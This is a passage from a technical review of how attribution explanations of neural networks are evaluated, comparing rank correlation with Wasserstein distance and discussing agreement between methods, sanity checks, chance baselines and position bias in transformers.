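Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations. Another reason they gave is that maps that look alike can have unrelated rankings. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the methods highlight roughly the same words, but their rankings have an average tau of 0.01. Neely and colleagues also doubt that every prediction has one ideal ranking. If two sentences contradict each other because of one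 word in each, there may be no fact about which word matters more.

The insurance example shows a problem with ranks that W1 would probably avoid. The doubt about whether an ideal ranking exists also applies to W1, because the distance would be large if two defensible maps highlighted words far apart in the text.

When accepted attribution methods agree little with one another, a low agreement score is weak evidence against a new method. A high score can still be informative, because unrelated methods would then rarely match by accident.

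The sceptics have also changed what they recommend in place of agreement. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the study, recommended diagnostic tests. The 2022 version recommends that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Matching intuition is a worse test of faithfulness, since a model can depend on words that no person would choose.

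### How much of the disagreement comes from ranks

Jukić and colleagues replied that rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement, and illustrated the problem with two attribution maps of a seven-word film review. Wasserstein distance largely avoids this problem, since the W1 between the two maps is only about 0.07.

But changing the score doesn't make the disagreement go away. On DistilBERT, average agreement across all pairs of methods was 0.15 to 0.18 by Kendall's tau and 0.28 to 0.36 by Pearson correlation, depending on the dataset. Neely and colleagues also report that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave results similar to Kendall's. Neither study measured W1, so many of the disagreements may be between neighbouring tokens.

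Jukić and colleagues then tried to raise agreement by changing the model. They suspected that methods disagree because the vector at each position contains information from many other tokens, which makes it hard to trace influence back to any one of them. Their more effective remedy, called tying, adds a penalty during training for the squared distance between each token's final vector and its original embedding:

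penalty = (1/n) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

| Dataset | Pearson, ordinary DistilBERT | Pearson, with tying | F1, ordinary | F1, with tying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Question types | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Full film reviews | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Agreement between attribution methods depends partly on the model being explained. The methods were the same before and after tying, so the improvement in agreement can't mean that they got better. Tying probably produces a model in which words contribute more separately, so methods that differ mainly in how they handle interactions give more similar results.

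Jukić and colleagues found that methods agreed less on examples the model learned easily than on ambiguous ones. When the task was classifying questions by type, the average Pearson correlation was 0.33 for easy examples and 0.50 for ambiguous ones. They suggest that an easy text contains many words pointing to the same answer, so small changes barely affect the output and give gradient-based methods little information. If so, a low agreement score on a text isn't evidence that the model handled it badly. They still defend agreement as one kind of evidence among several, but admit that it assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify.

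### Agreement because of a shared formula

Attribution methods can agree without being right, most simply when they perform the same calculation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that several methods with different names are equivalent under certain conditions.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed. Ancona and colleagues showed that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input, except that it replaces the slope f′(z) of each unit's activation function with the ratio f(z)/z. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope and ratio are both 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the two methods give identical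 maps. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) repeats this result as part of a wider classification. For other activation functions, the methods can differ a lot. With tanh at z = 2, for example, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48.

DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the change in a unit's output to the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. With a zero baseline, no bias terms in the network, and a function that passes through zero, this ratio is again f(z)/z. Integrated gradients also matches these methods in ReLU networks without bias terms, because scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant from zero to the input.

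In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients gave x₁ all the credit and blank-out divided it equally. For positive inputs, ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the function exactly, and this is a small ReLU network with no constant terms. Gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT therefore give the same map as integrated gradients, with identical ranks and a W1 of 0 between them. In a vote among the five methods, blank-out would lose four to one, even though the other four are equivalent in this case.

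Transformers don't meet these conditions because attention multiplies vectors together. The formulas can then give different results, as the low correlations between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT suggest. Jukić and colleagues found a correlation of exactly 1 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP for a BiLSTM on all four datasets, but this agreement doesn't confirm that either method is accurate.

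Attention rollout and gradients also have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Consider a simplified network whose layers only mix token vectors, with fixed attention weights:

h_i ← (1 − λ) h_i + λ Σ_j W_ij h_j

After all the layers, the last vector is h = Σ_j P_j e_j, where P_j is the rollout weight of token j. If the output is u · h for some fixed vector u, its gradient for token j is P_j u, which has norm P_j ‖u‖. Scaling these norms to sum to 1 gives P_j exactly, so the rollout and gradient profiles are identical in this network. Blank-out gives P_j |u · e_j|, which is also proportional to P_j when averaged over many texts, if the mix of words is the same at every position.

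Real models add feed-forward layers, normalisation, matrices that transform the vectors, and attention weights that change with the input. Herasimchyk and colleagues' comparison tests whether these parts change the positional shape of the gradients. A match isn't guaranteed, since attention-only rollout has the same kind of formula and fails badly. But a match mainly supports the claim that rollout approximates gradients well. It gives less independent support to the claim that either one measures influence correctly. Repeating the comparison with blank-out helps less than it would if blank-out had nothing in common with them.

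### Agreement because of a shared bias

Methods with different formulas can still share a bias towards the same positions or words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases by training models on data with nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT with ten random seeds each, applied six attribution methods, and recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in 1,000 test texts.

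They expected an unbiased method to choose every position about equally often. To measure departures from this, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the sequences of full stops and commas, the distances for position were:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A version of SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
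| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 |

For ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. For BERT, attributions mostly favoured the end of the text. BERT showed the same tendency when it learned a real task, detecting statements about causes, with an F1 score above 0.98. Kamp and colleagues presented the same three sentences in all six orders, so that no position had better evidence overall. Attributions still leaned slightly towards the last sentence.

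If two methods both tend to assign more attribution to tokens near the end of the input, their maps will agree to some extent whatever the words are. This affects W1 as well as rank correlation, and it affects corpus profiles most of all, because averaging does not remove a positional bias.

One finding by Kamp and colleagues seems to support treating agreement as validation. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method whose preferences for token position differed most from the other methods' was also the furthest from an even distribution. The same was true of preferences between kinds of token in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation unlike all the others is more likely to be unreliable.

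If most attribution methods are only mildly biased, one would expect a strongly biased one to stand out. Comparing methods would not help if most of them shared a strong bias. In the reported results, a method's closeness to the rest also didn't reliably identify it as the least biased. The results therefore give some reason to distrust an outlier, but little reason to trust a method because it agrees with the others.

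It is also unclear how much of the unevenness is error. A model that has learned nothing useful still produces outputs, and those outputs may depend more on some positions than others. Kamp and colleagues note that their measure combines the bias of the model with the bias of the method, though they conclude that the outliers' bias probably comes from the method. If theories that derive position bias from architecture are right, an uneven gradient map could be an accurate description of the model. (Those theories mostly concern models with a causal mask, which BERT and ModernBERT don't have.)

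### Agreement because someone trained for it

Schwarzschild and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for when two attribution methods disagree about a model's predictions. They used plain gradients and integrated gradients as the two methods, and measured agreement with a mixture of Spearman and Pearson correlation. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

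The data were numerical tables about bank customers, house prices and electricity, not text. On the housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. The share also rose for methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for LIME and SmoothGrad.

The cost in test accuracy depended on λ:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Consensus, λ = 0.5 | Consensus, λ = 0.75 |
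| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank customers | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| House prices | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

With the stronger setting, the network lost most of its advantage over a linear model on house prices. The networks also became closer to linear as λ rose, but that can't fully explain the gain in agreement, because ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, made networks similarly linear and barely increased agreement.

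Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the explanations still carried information by adding as many random features as there were real ones and counting how often a random feature reached the top five. Consensus training made this less common or left it unchanged for all six methods on the bank and electricity data, but made it more common for five of the six on the house price data. There, the rate for SHAP rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, still far below the 98.5% expected by chance. Either SHAP became less accurate or the new model used the random features more. In both cases, agreement improved while the result on a separate check got worse.

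Schwarzschild and colleagues present consensus as a way to make the choice of method matter less, and don't claim that it makes a model easier to interpret on its own. That seems a fair use, as long as nobody cites the agreement as evidence that the maps are right. A text model trained this way would probably also have lower W1 distances between its maps, since the Pearson term rewards similar amounts as well as similar order. The objection doesn't apply to the studies of position bias, which used existing models not trained to make rollout match gradients.

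### Maps that survive scrambled weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that doesn't require a correct map. It scores the agreement between a method's map of a trained model and the same method's map after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. High agreement counts against the method, because a map that stays the same can't depend on anything the model learned.

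"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested image classifiers by scrambling their weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a model. The paper also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from normally trained networks.

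For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels. When they ranked them by signed score, the Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. It stayed high for much longer when they used absolute values, because both methods multiply gradients by the input, which doesn't change when the weights do.

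A small example shows the effect. Take four inputs and two unrelated sets of gradients:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input value | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient, first model | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Gradient, second model | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Product, first model | 4.0 | −2.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Product, second model | −4.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

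Spearman's ρ between the products is −0.8 with signs and 1 without them, and the W1 between the two influence profiles is only 0.05. W1 has the same problem because an influence profile always drops the signs. The effect is probably weaker for text than for pictures with large blank areas, because token embeddings are rarely close to zero. Gradient norms avoid this effect because they don't multiply by the input, which is a point in their favour as a reference.

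A corpus profile of gradient norms might still do badly on a test that scrambles the model's weights. Chowdhury found a U-shape in both an untrained Qwen2 network and the trained model, so much of the profile's shape would remain after scrambling. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map which ignores the learned weights can still provide information about the architecture, which is the subject of these theories of position bias. But the profile would be a poor way to find out what a particular model had learned.

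Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned what the tests prove. They pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only one object, so a good map of the trained network and a good map of a random network may both highlight the digit. Their similarity doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps from a trained model and a random one ought to differ. In one task, each picture joined two objects, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained model and both objects in the random one, so it passed the test it had failed before. Their evidence is mostly example pictures, which is a weakness because Adebayo and colleagues found that visual comparison can be misleading. Still, they make a plausible case that, when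 the task is suitable, the test is too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depended on the randomisation technique, and suggested that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. For integrated gradients on an image model, Spearman correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. Some of that fall could be due to noise, which lowers rank correlation heavily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which still uses the randomisation test, shows that the choice of score also affects the result. After the final classification layer of an image model was randomised, rank correlation between the old and new maps fell more steeply than Pearson correlation did.

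## Whether the two scores favour the same explanation

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether rank correlation and Wasserstein distance favour the same explanation. Its February version, titled *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, scored the same predictions against the gradient profile by both Spearman correlation and W1, for five ALiBi models on three corpora.

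Herasimchyk and colleagues compared attention-only rollout with two rollouts that include the residual term. One has no content, so it uses only the distance between tokens, not the words themselves. The other has constant content, a rough stand-in for the effect of the words on attention. When they averaged that effect over 1,000 texts, they found one roughly constant value for pairs of different tokens and another for a token paired with itself.

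Adding the same number to every attention score doesn't change the softmax, so only the difference δ between these two values matters. This difference multiplies the weight a token gives itself by e^δ before normalisation. With four tokens and no distance effect, δ = 1 raises that weight from 0.25 to 0.48. A positive δ keeps more influence where it already is, which moves the predicted profile towards the end of the text.

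| Model | Corpus | ρ, no content | ρ, constant content | W1, no content | W1, constant content | Same winner? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-RW-7B | FineWeb-Edu | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.16 | yes |
| Falcon-RW-7B | DCLM | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.15 | yes |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.13 | yes |
| MPT-7B | FineWeb-Edu | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.10 | yes |
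| MPT-7B | DCLM | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.12 | yes |
| MPT-7B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.06 | no |
| MPT-30B | FineWeb-Edu | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.05 | yes |
| MPT-30B | DCLM | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.03 | yes |
| MPT-30B | Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.09 | yes |
| BLOOM-7B | FineWeb-Edu | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.18 | yes |
| BLOOM-7B | DCLM | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | yes |
| BLOOM-7B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.14 | yes |
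| BLOOM-176B | FineWeb-Edu | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.01 | no |
| BLOOM-176B | DCLM | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.02 | no |
| BLOOM-176B | Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.05 | no |

The two scores favour different explanations in 4 of the 15 comparisons, which is enough to change which one is better overall. The rollout without content does better on rank correlation in 9 of the 15 and on average (0.76 against 0.72). Constant content does better on W1 in 10 of the 15 and on average (0.10 against 0.12). A researcher would probably drop the content term if they looked only at rank correlation and keep it if they looked only at W1.

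The two scores agree on the residual term. Attention-only rollout ranks last by both in all 15 cases, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.35 and distances from 0.58 to 0.69.

The corpus on which the no-content rollout works best also depends on the score. For MPT-7B and both BLOOM models, the two scores rank the three corpora in opposite orders. Wikipedia has the highest rank correlation and the largest W1, while DCLM has the lowest correlation and the smallest W1.

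### How the splits arise

As with the five-token profiles A and B, one prediction can get the order right while another gets the amounts nearly right. Here is a U-shaped reference over ten positions, in percent, with one prediction of each kind:

| Profile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ρ | W1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 40 | | |
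| Too much at the start | 25 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Wrong order in the middle | 15 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The first prediction moves 10% of the influence from one end of the text to the other without changing any rank. The second reverses the order of five positions but moves only 6% of the influence, all of it a short distance.

BLOOM-176B on FineWeb-Edu shows a similar pattern. One rollout is 0.08 from the gradient profile and the other is 0.01 from it, so the two rollouts must be between 0.07 and 0.09 apart. The content term therefore moved influence by about 8% of the text's length. Nearly all of that movement was toward the gradient profile, but the term still made the token ranking slightly worse.

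The split for MPT-7B arises because the corpora differ. The W1 of attention-only rollout, which is roughly the mean position of the gradient profile, is 0.59 on DCLM and 0.66 on Wikipedia, so the measured influence lies later on Wikipedia by about 7% of the text's length. The no-content rollout can adjust to this shift only through λ, its only corpus-dependent part, and its W1 rises by the same 0.07. The constant-content rollout already placed influence later, so it fits Wikipedia better than DCLM. Rank correlation is higher for the no-content rollout on both corpora.

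Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the lower rank correlations to small local changes in rank. They describe the correlations as consistently high and the distances as uniformly small, and conclude that the theory predicts both the order and the shape of the profiles.

"Consistently high" seems to overstate a column of correlations that includes 0.48, or 0.41 with constant content. The changes in rank aren't always small either. By the formula for Spearman's ρ, the typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank is about √((1 − ρ)/6) times the number of positions. That is 17% of the positions for a correlation of 0.83 and 23% for 0.68, or about 59 places in a text of 256 tokens.

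Differences that large can come from a smooth change in the whole curve. A U-shaped profile passes through most levels of influence twice, once on each side, so the ranks depend on how positions on the left compare with those on the right. Two curves that each rise equally fast on both sides of their lowest point have a rank correlation of 0.81 if that point is halfway through the text in one and 40% of the way through in the other. The correlation drops to 0.42 if the second curve's lowest point is 30% of the way through. When the curves are shallow, the W1 between them is very small. The content term could have this effect because it moves influence from the left side to the right.

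A separate measurement gives some support to the W1 result for BLOOM-176B, which is that adding constant content improves the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how uniform each model's average content scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1. BLOOM-176B had the most uniform scores, at 0.84 for pairs of different tokens and 0.86 for tokens paired with themselves. Constant content is therefore a better approximation for BLOOM-176B than for the other models, so adding it should improve the prediction. Falcon-RW-7B doesn't fit this pattern. Its content scores were among the least uniform, at 0.45 and 0.53, yet adding constant content improved both its rank correlation and its W1.

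The May and October 2026 versions report only W1, so they don't show whether the October formula for λ, which lowers W1 on average, also improves the order of the positions. Chowdhury cites the rank correlations of this work as 0.88 to 0.98, but in the February table the no-content correlations run from 0.48 to 0.98, and 5 of the 15 are at least 0.88. With constant content, they run from 0.41 to 0.96, and 4 are at least 0.88.

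### A deeper valley with the same ranks

Two profiles can have a perfect rank correlation even when one shows much stronger neglect of the middle of a text. In Chowdhury's comparison of untrained and trained Qwen2, the ratio between the profile's highest and lowest points rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Raising every value of the untrained profile to the power 1.5 would increase the ratio by the same amount, since 100^1.5 = 1,000, without changing any ranks. Training did change some ranks, because it also added spikes to the profile.

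W1 is only weakly sensitive to such a change. Suppose influence grows exponentially from the middle of the text towards both ends, and is 100 times greater at the ends than in the middle. Increasing this ratio to 1,000 cuts the middle third's share of total influence from 3.7% to 0.9%, but the W1 between the two profiles is only about 0.03. A theory of why models lose information in the middle should predict this fourfold drop, so a researcher testing one would do better to report the middle third's share, or the ratio itself, alongside either score.

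The same weakness affects another of Chowdhury's results. The profiles of the untrained network with and without RoPE had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, and Chowdhury calls their shapes identical. The correlation shows that the values in the two profiles are in nearly the same order, but one valley could still be much deeper than the other. The mathematical argument that RoPE has no effect on random vectors is stronger evidence for the claim.

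### Strong and weak effects in an image model

The order of weak effects can also be much harder to predict than the size of strong ones. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied features inside FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. A feature here is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as the word "dog". They built graphs that predict how strongly each feature influences others, and tested these predictions by removing features from the original model.

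For each of 86 graphs, they removed the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured the effect on each of the other 29. This gave 870 pairs of predicted and actual effects per graph. In the 35 graphs that explain a feature of the text-processing part of the model, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76 and the median Spearman correlation was 0.56. In the 51 graphs for the image-processing part, the medians were 0.78 and 0.69.

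Mazur and colleagues attribute the gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations to scatter among the weaker effects. The graphs predict the few strong pairs well, which keeps the Pearson correlation high. Two weaker pairs with similar predicted effects can have actual effects that differ by a factor of ten or more, so their order is mostly noise, which lowers the Spearman correlation. The scatter was wider for text features, so their Spearman correlation was lower, though their Pearson correlation was about the same.

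The gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations is too large to come from a difference in scale. If the effects followed a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.76 would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.74. The experiment compares pairs of features instead of token maps, and the features have no positions along a line, so W1 has no direct equivalent here. But a token map of a long text could easily show the same gap, because a long text also has a few strong influences and many weak ones.

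### Each score has its own best map

Even a researcher who knows everything there is to know about the reference may have to give a different answer for each score. Kümmerer and colleagues made this point about gaze prediction in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. The same holds for token profiles. Suppose the reference is equally likely to be any of these three:

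| Possible reference | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

W1 adds up the gaps between cumulative totals, and the median minimises the total gap to a set of numbers. The best prediction by W1 therefore uses the median cumulative total after each token. The totals after token 1 are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, with a median of 0.40. The totals after token 2 are 0.62, 0.90 and 0.56, with a median of 0.62. These medians give the profile (0.40, 0.22, 0.38), which ranks token 2 last.

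For Spearman correlation, the best prediction orders the tokens by their average rank across the three references. Token 2 comes first with an average rank of 1.67, followed by token 1 at 2.00 and token 3 at 2.33. This order has an average correlation of 0.33 with the references. The best profile by W1 uses the same information but ranks token 2 last, and its average correlation is −0.17.

A researcher who tries several versions of a theory and keeps the one with the best score may end up with a map that suits the score rather than a better explanation of the model. Choosing the score before running the comparison reduces this risk. Wasserstein distance (W1) is better for a theory about which part of a text has influence, and rank correlation is better for one that predicts only which tokens matter more than others.

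### Reading the two scores together

Reporting both scores helps because each combination suggests a different kind of error. The February results contain an example of every combination:

| Rank correlation | W1 | Likely meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Small | The order is mostly right and the influence is in roughly the right place | BLOOM-176B, constant content, Wikipedia (0.96 and 0.05) |
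| High | Large | The order is mostly right, but too much influence is in the wrong part of the text | Falcon-RW-7B, constant content, FineWeb-Edu (0.90 and 0.16) |
| Low | Small | The influence is in roughly the right place, but the order of many positions is wrong | MPT-30B, constant content, DCLM (0.63 and 0.03) |
| Low | Large | The prediction is wrong about both order and location | Falcon-RW-7B, attention-only, Wikipedia (−0.83 and 0.68) |

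A low correlation with a small W1 is the hardest combination to interpret. The prediction may only misorder positions that hardly matter, or it may flatten a sharp peak or shift it to the neighbouring token. Also reporting total variation can help distinguish these cases.

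## How good a score must be to mean anything

Whether a rank correlation of 0.63 is low, or a W1 of 0.16 is large, depends on the texts and the models, so a researcher needs two more numbers to interpret a score. The null baseline is the score of a map that carries no information of the kind under test. The noise ceiling is the score two accepted measures of the same influence get when compared with each other.

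### Chance levels vary

Genetics shows how much a baseline can vary. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. To test an attribution map of a model that recognises binding sites, researchers often check how much of the known motif lies in the stretch of DNA with the highest attribution. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, point out that a random stretch also recovers some of the motif. If the motif has L letters and the input has N, the expected share is

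π = L/(N − L + 1)

For inputs of 512 letters, π ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 across 268 transcription factors, entirely because their motifs differ in length. A recovery rate of 0.04 would be three times chance for one factor and slightly below chance for another.

Their correction puts chance at 0 and a perfect score s = 1 at 1:

adjusted score = (s − π)/(1 − π)

An earlier study had treated the factor GATA1 as a failure and MAX as a success. Han and Kim report the reverse, with adjusted scores of 0.48 for GATA1 and 0.31 for MAX, and present this reversal as a result of the correction. But the raw scores on their own models were already 0.50 and 0.34, so the correction did not change the order. The correction matters more for two other factors, because it shows that their recovery of about 0.01 is no better than chance.

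Two attribution methods will also agree to some extent by chance. Han and Kim warn against treating 0.5 as a natural midpoint. If each method picks 20 positions out of 512 at random, the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in at least one list averages 0.02. In a text of 40 tokens, it would average about a third.

### Choosing a baseline

Four baselines are useful for token maps, and each sets a different test:

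| Baseline | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled map | The scores, but not which tokens they belong to | The scores are on roughly the right tokens |
| Map of a different text | The method's general habits, such as favouring the first token | The map depends on this text |
| Position-only map | The average influence at each position | The map reflects the words as well as their positions |
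| Flat profile | Nothing | The prediction has some of the reference's unevenness |

The position-only map is a good baseline for a single text, but not for a theory of position bias, because that map is what the theory is meant to predict. A flat profile is a better baseline for such a theory. Its rank correlation with another profile is undefined, but W1 can still be computed.

Shuffling gives a Spearman correlation of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n tokens, which is 0.5 for five tokens and 0.06 for 256. For W1, shuffling a long map usually gives about the same baseline as a flat profile, because shuffling spreads the influence roughly evenly over the text.

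A flat map can also set the chance level too low. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied models that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Researchers usually check whether the attribution falls on the left ventricle, and take the ventricle's share of the picture as the chance level. This assumes that uninformative maps are flat, but a network's architecture gives its maps some structure even when they carry no information. Han and Kim put random maps through the same scoring procedure and measured a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the picture.

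A comparable baseline for rollout would keep the measured λ_t but spread attention evenly over the allowed tokens. Comparing it with the full prediction would show how much the model's actual attention pattern adds.

### Agreement between language models

Different language models attend to much the same tokens in a text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token receives, averaged over the positions that attend to it and over all the heads in a model. For 16 models and 100 documents, they compared each model's map with the average map of the others. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.86, but it fell to 0.03 when the average map came from a different document.

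The baseline is this low partly because the method corrects for position. It divides each document into 50 sections and subtracts the average rank in each section, so the correlation can't rise just because both maps give more weight to the start or end of the text. Without this step, the map of a different document might have scored well above zero.

Gradient norms had a correlation of 0.77 with the other models' average, again compared with 0.03 for a different document. Most of the 16 models came from two families, and related models tend to agree. Leaving a model's own family out of the average lowered the correlation to 0.81 for attention and 0.68 for gradients.

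Maiorca and colleagues also ran a larger test on 67 models and 850 documents, this time weighting attention by the size of the vector that each head passes on. The correlation was 0.867, with a baseline of 0.015. For a ceiling, they used ten copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random training seed. Each copy had a correlation of 0.942 with the average of the other nine, so the result for different models is 92% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling.

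That percentage depends on which model sets the ceiling. Copies of a 14-million-parameter Pythia reached only 0.78, which is below the score for different models, while copies of a 160-million-parameter one reached 0.95. The score also comes from a comparison with an average, which removes some of what is peculiar to each model, so the ceiling needs to be measured against an average too. Without averaging, two different models had a mean correlation of 0.76, and two copies of Pythia-410M had a mean correlation of 0.90.

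A map from a different document is a rather easy baseline to beat. Maiorca and colleagues also tried to predict the average attention map from word properties such as grammatical role, length, frequency and predictability. Their prediction correlated at 0.52 with the average map, compared with 0.88 for a single model's map. Agreement within the Pythia group was 0.60 on random tokens and 0.83 on real text, though the random texts covered fewer characters. Much of the agreement therefore doesn't require the models to process the text's meaning in the same way.

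A mediocre score can also be good if the comparison doesn't allow much higher ones. Mamba models have no attention, but their gradient-based maps had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention map of the other models. The same kind of map from a small transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reached only 0.50. The Mamba scores were therefore close to the highest this comparison allows, and far above the score of a map based on position alone.

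### A flat profile in the position-bias study

Herasimchyk and colleagues compare their adaptive rollout with attention-only rollout and fixed mixing, but not with a flat profile. At 256 tokens, a flat profile would be much harder to beat than either baseline, because both baselines put most of the influence near the start of the text.

Their published distances put a lower limit on how far the flat profile is from the gradients. (The calculation that follows is not in their paper.) Suppose the attention-only profile lies earlier than the gradient profile throughout, meaning that its cumulative total is never smaller. The W1 between them then equals the gap in their mean positions. The attention-only profile's mean position can't be below 0, so the gradient profile's mean position is at least as large as this W1. A flat profile has a mean position of 0.5, and W1 is never smaller than the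 gap in means. Therefore

W1(flat, gradient) ≥ W1(attention-only, gradient) − 0.5

The assumption is plausible for these texts, because attention-only rollout puts nearly everything at the start. Here are the distances from the gradient profile on FineWeb-Edu, with the distance of the blank-out profile in the last column:

| Model | Attention-only | Flat, at least | Adaptive rollout | Blank-out |
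| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| MPT-7B | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| MPT-30B | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
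| SmolLM3-3B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The adaptive rollout's distance is above the lower limit for the flat profile's distance in five of the ten models, and equal to it in BLOOM-7B1. We therefore can't rule out from the published table that a flat profile does as well as the rollout in these six models. The same is true of seven models on DCLM but none on Wikipedia, where the gradient profiles lie further towards the end.

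Over all 30 combinations of model and corpus, the flat profile's mean distance is at least 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the adaptive rollout. If the assumption holds, the rollout therefore beats a flat profile on average, by at least about 23%. That improvement could be much smaller than the 85% that Herasimchyk and colleagues report relative to attention-only rollout.

The real improvement is probably larger, because the flat profile's distance equals the lower limit only if all its influence has to move in the same direction. A U-shaped reference requires some movement in both directions. For the ten-position U-shaped reference in the comparison of the two scores, the limit is 0.153 and the flat profile's actual distance is 0.167. If a reference had half its influence at each end, the limit would be 0 and the distance about 0.25. Anyone with the gradient profiles could calculate the exact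 distances in seconds.

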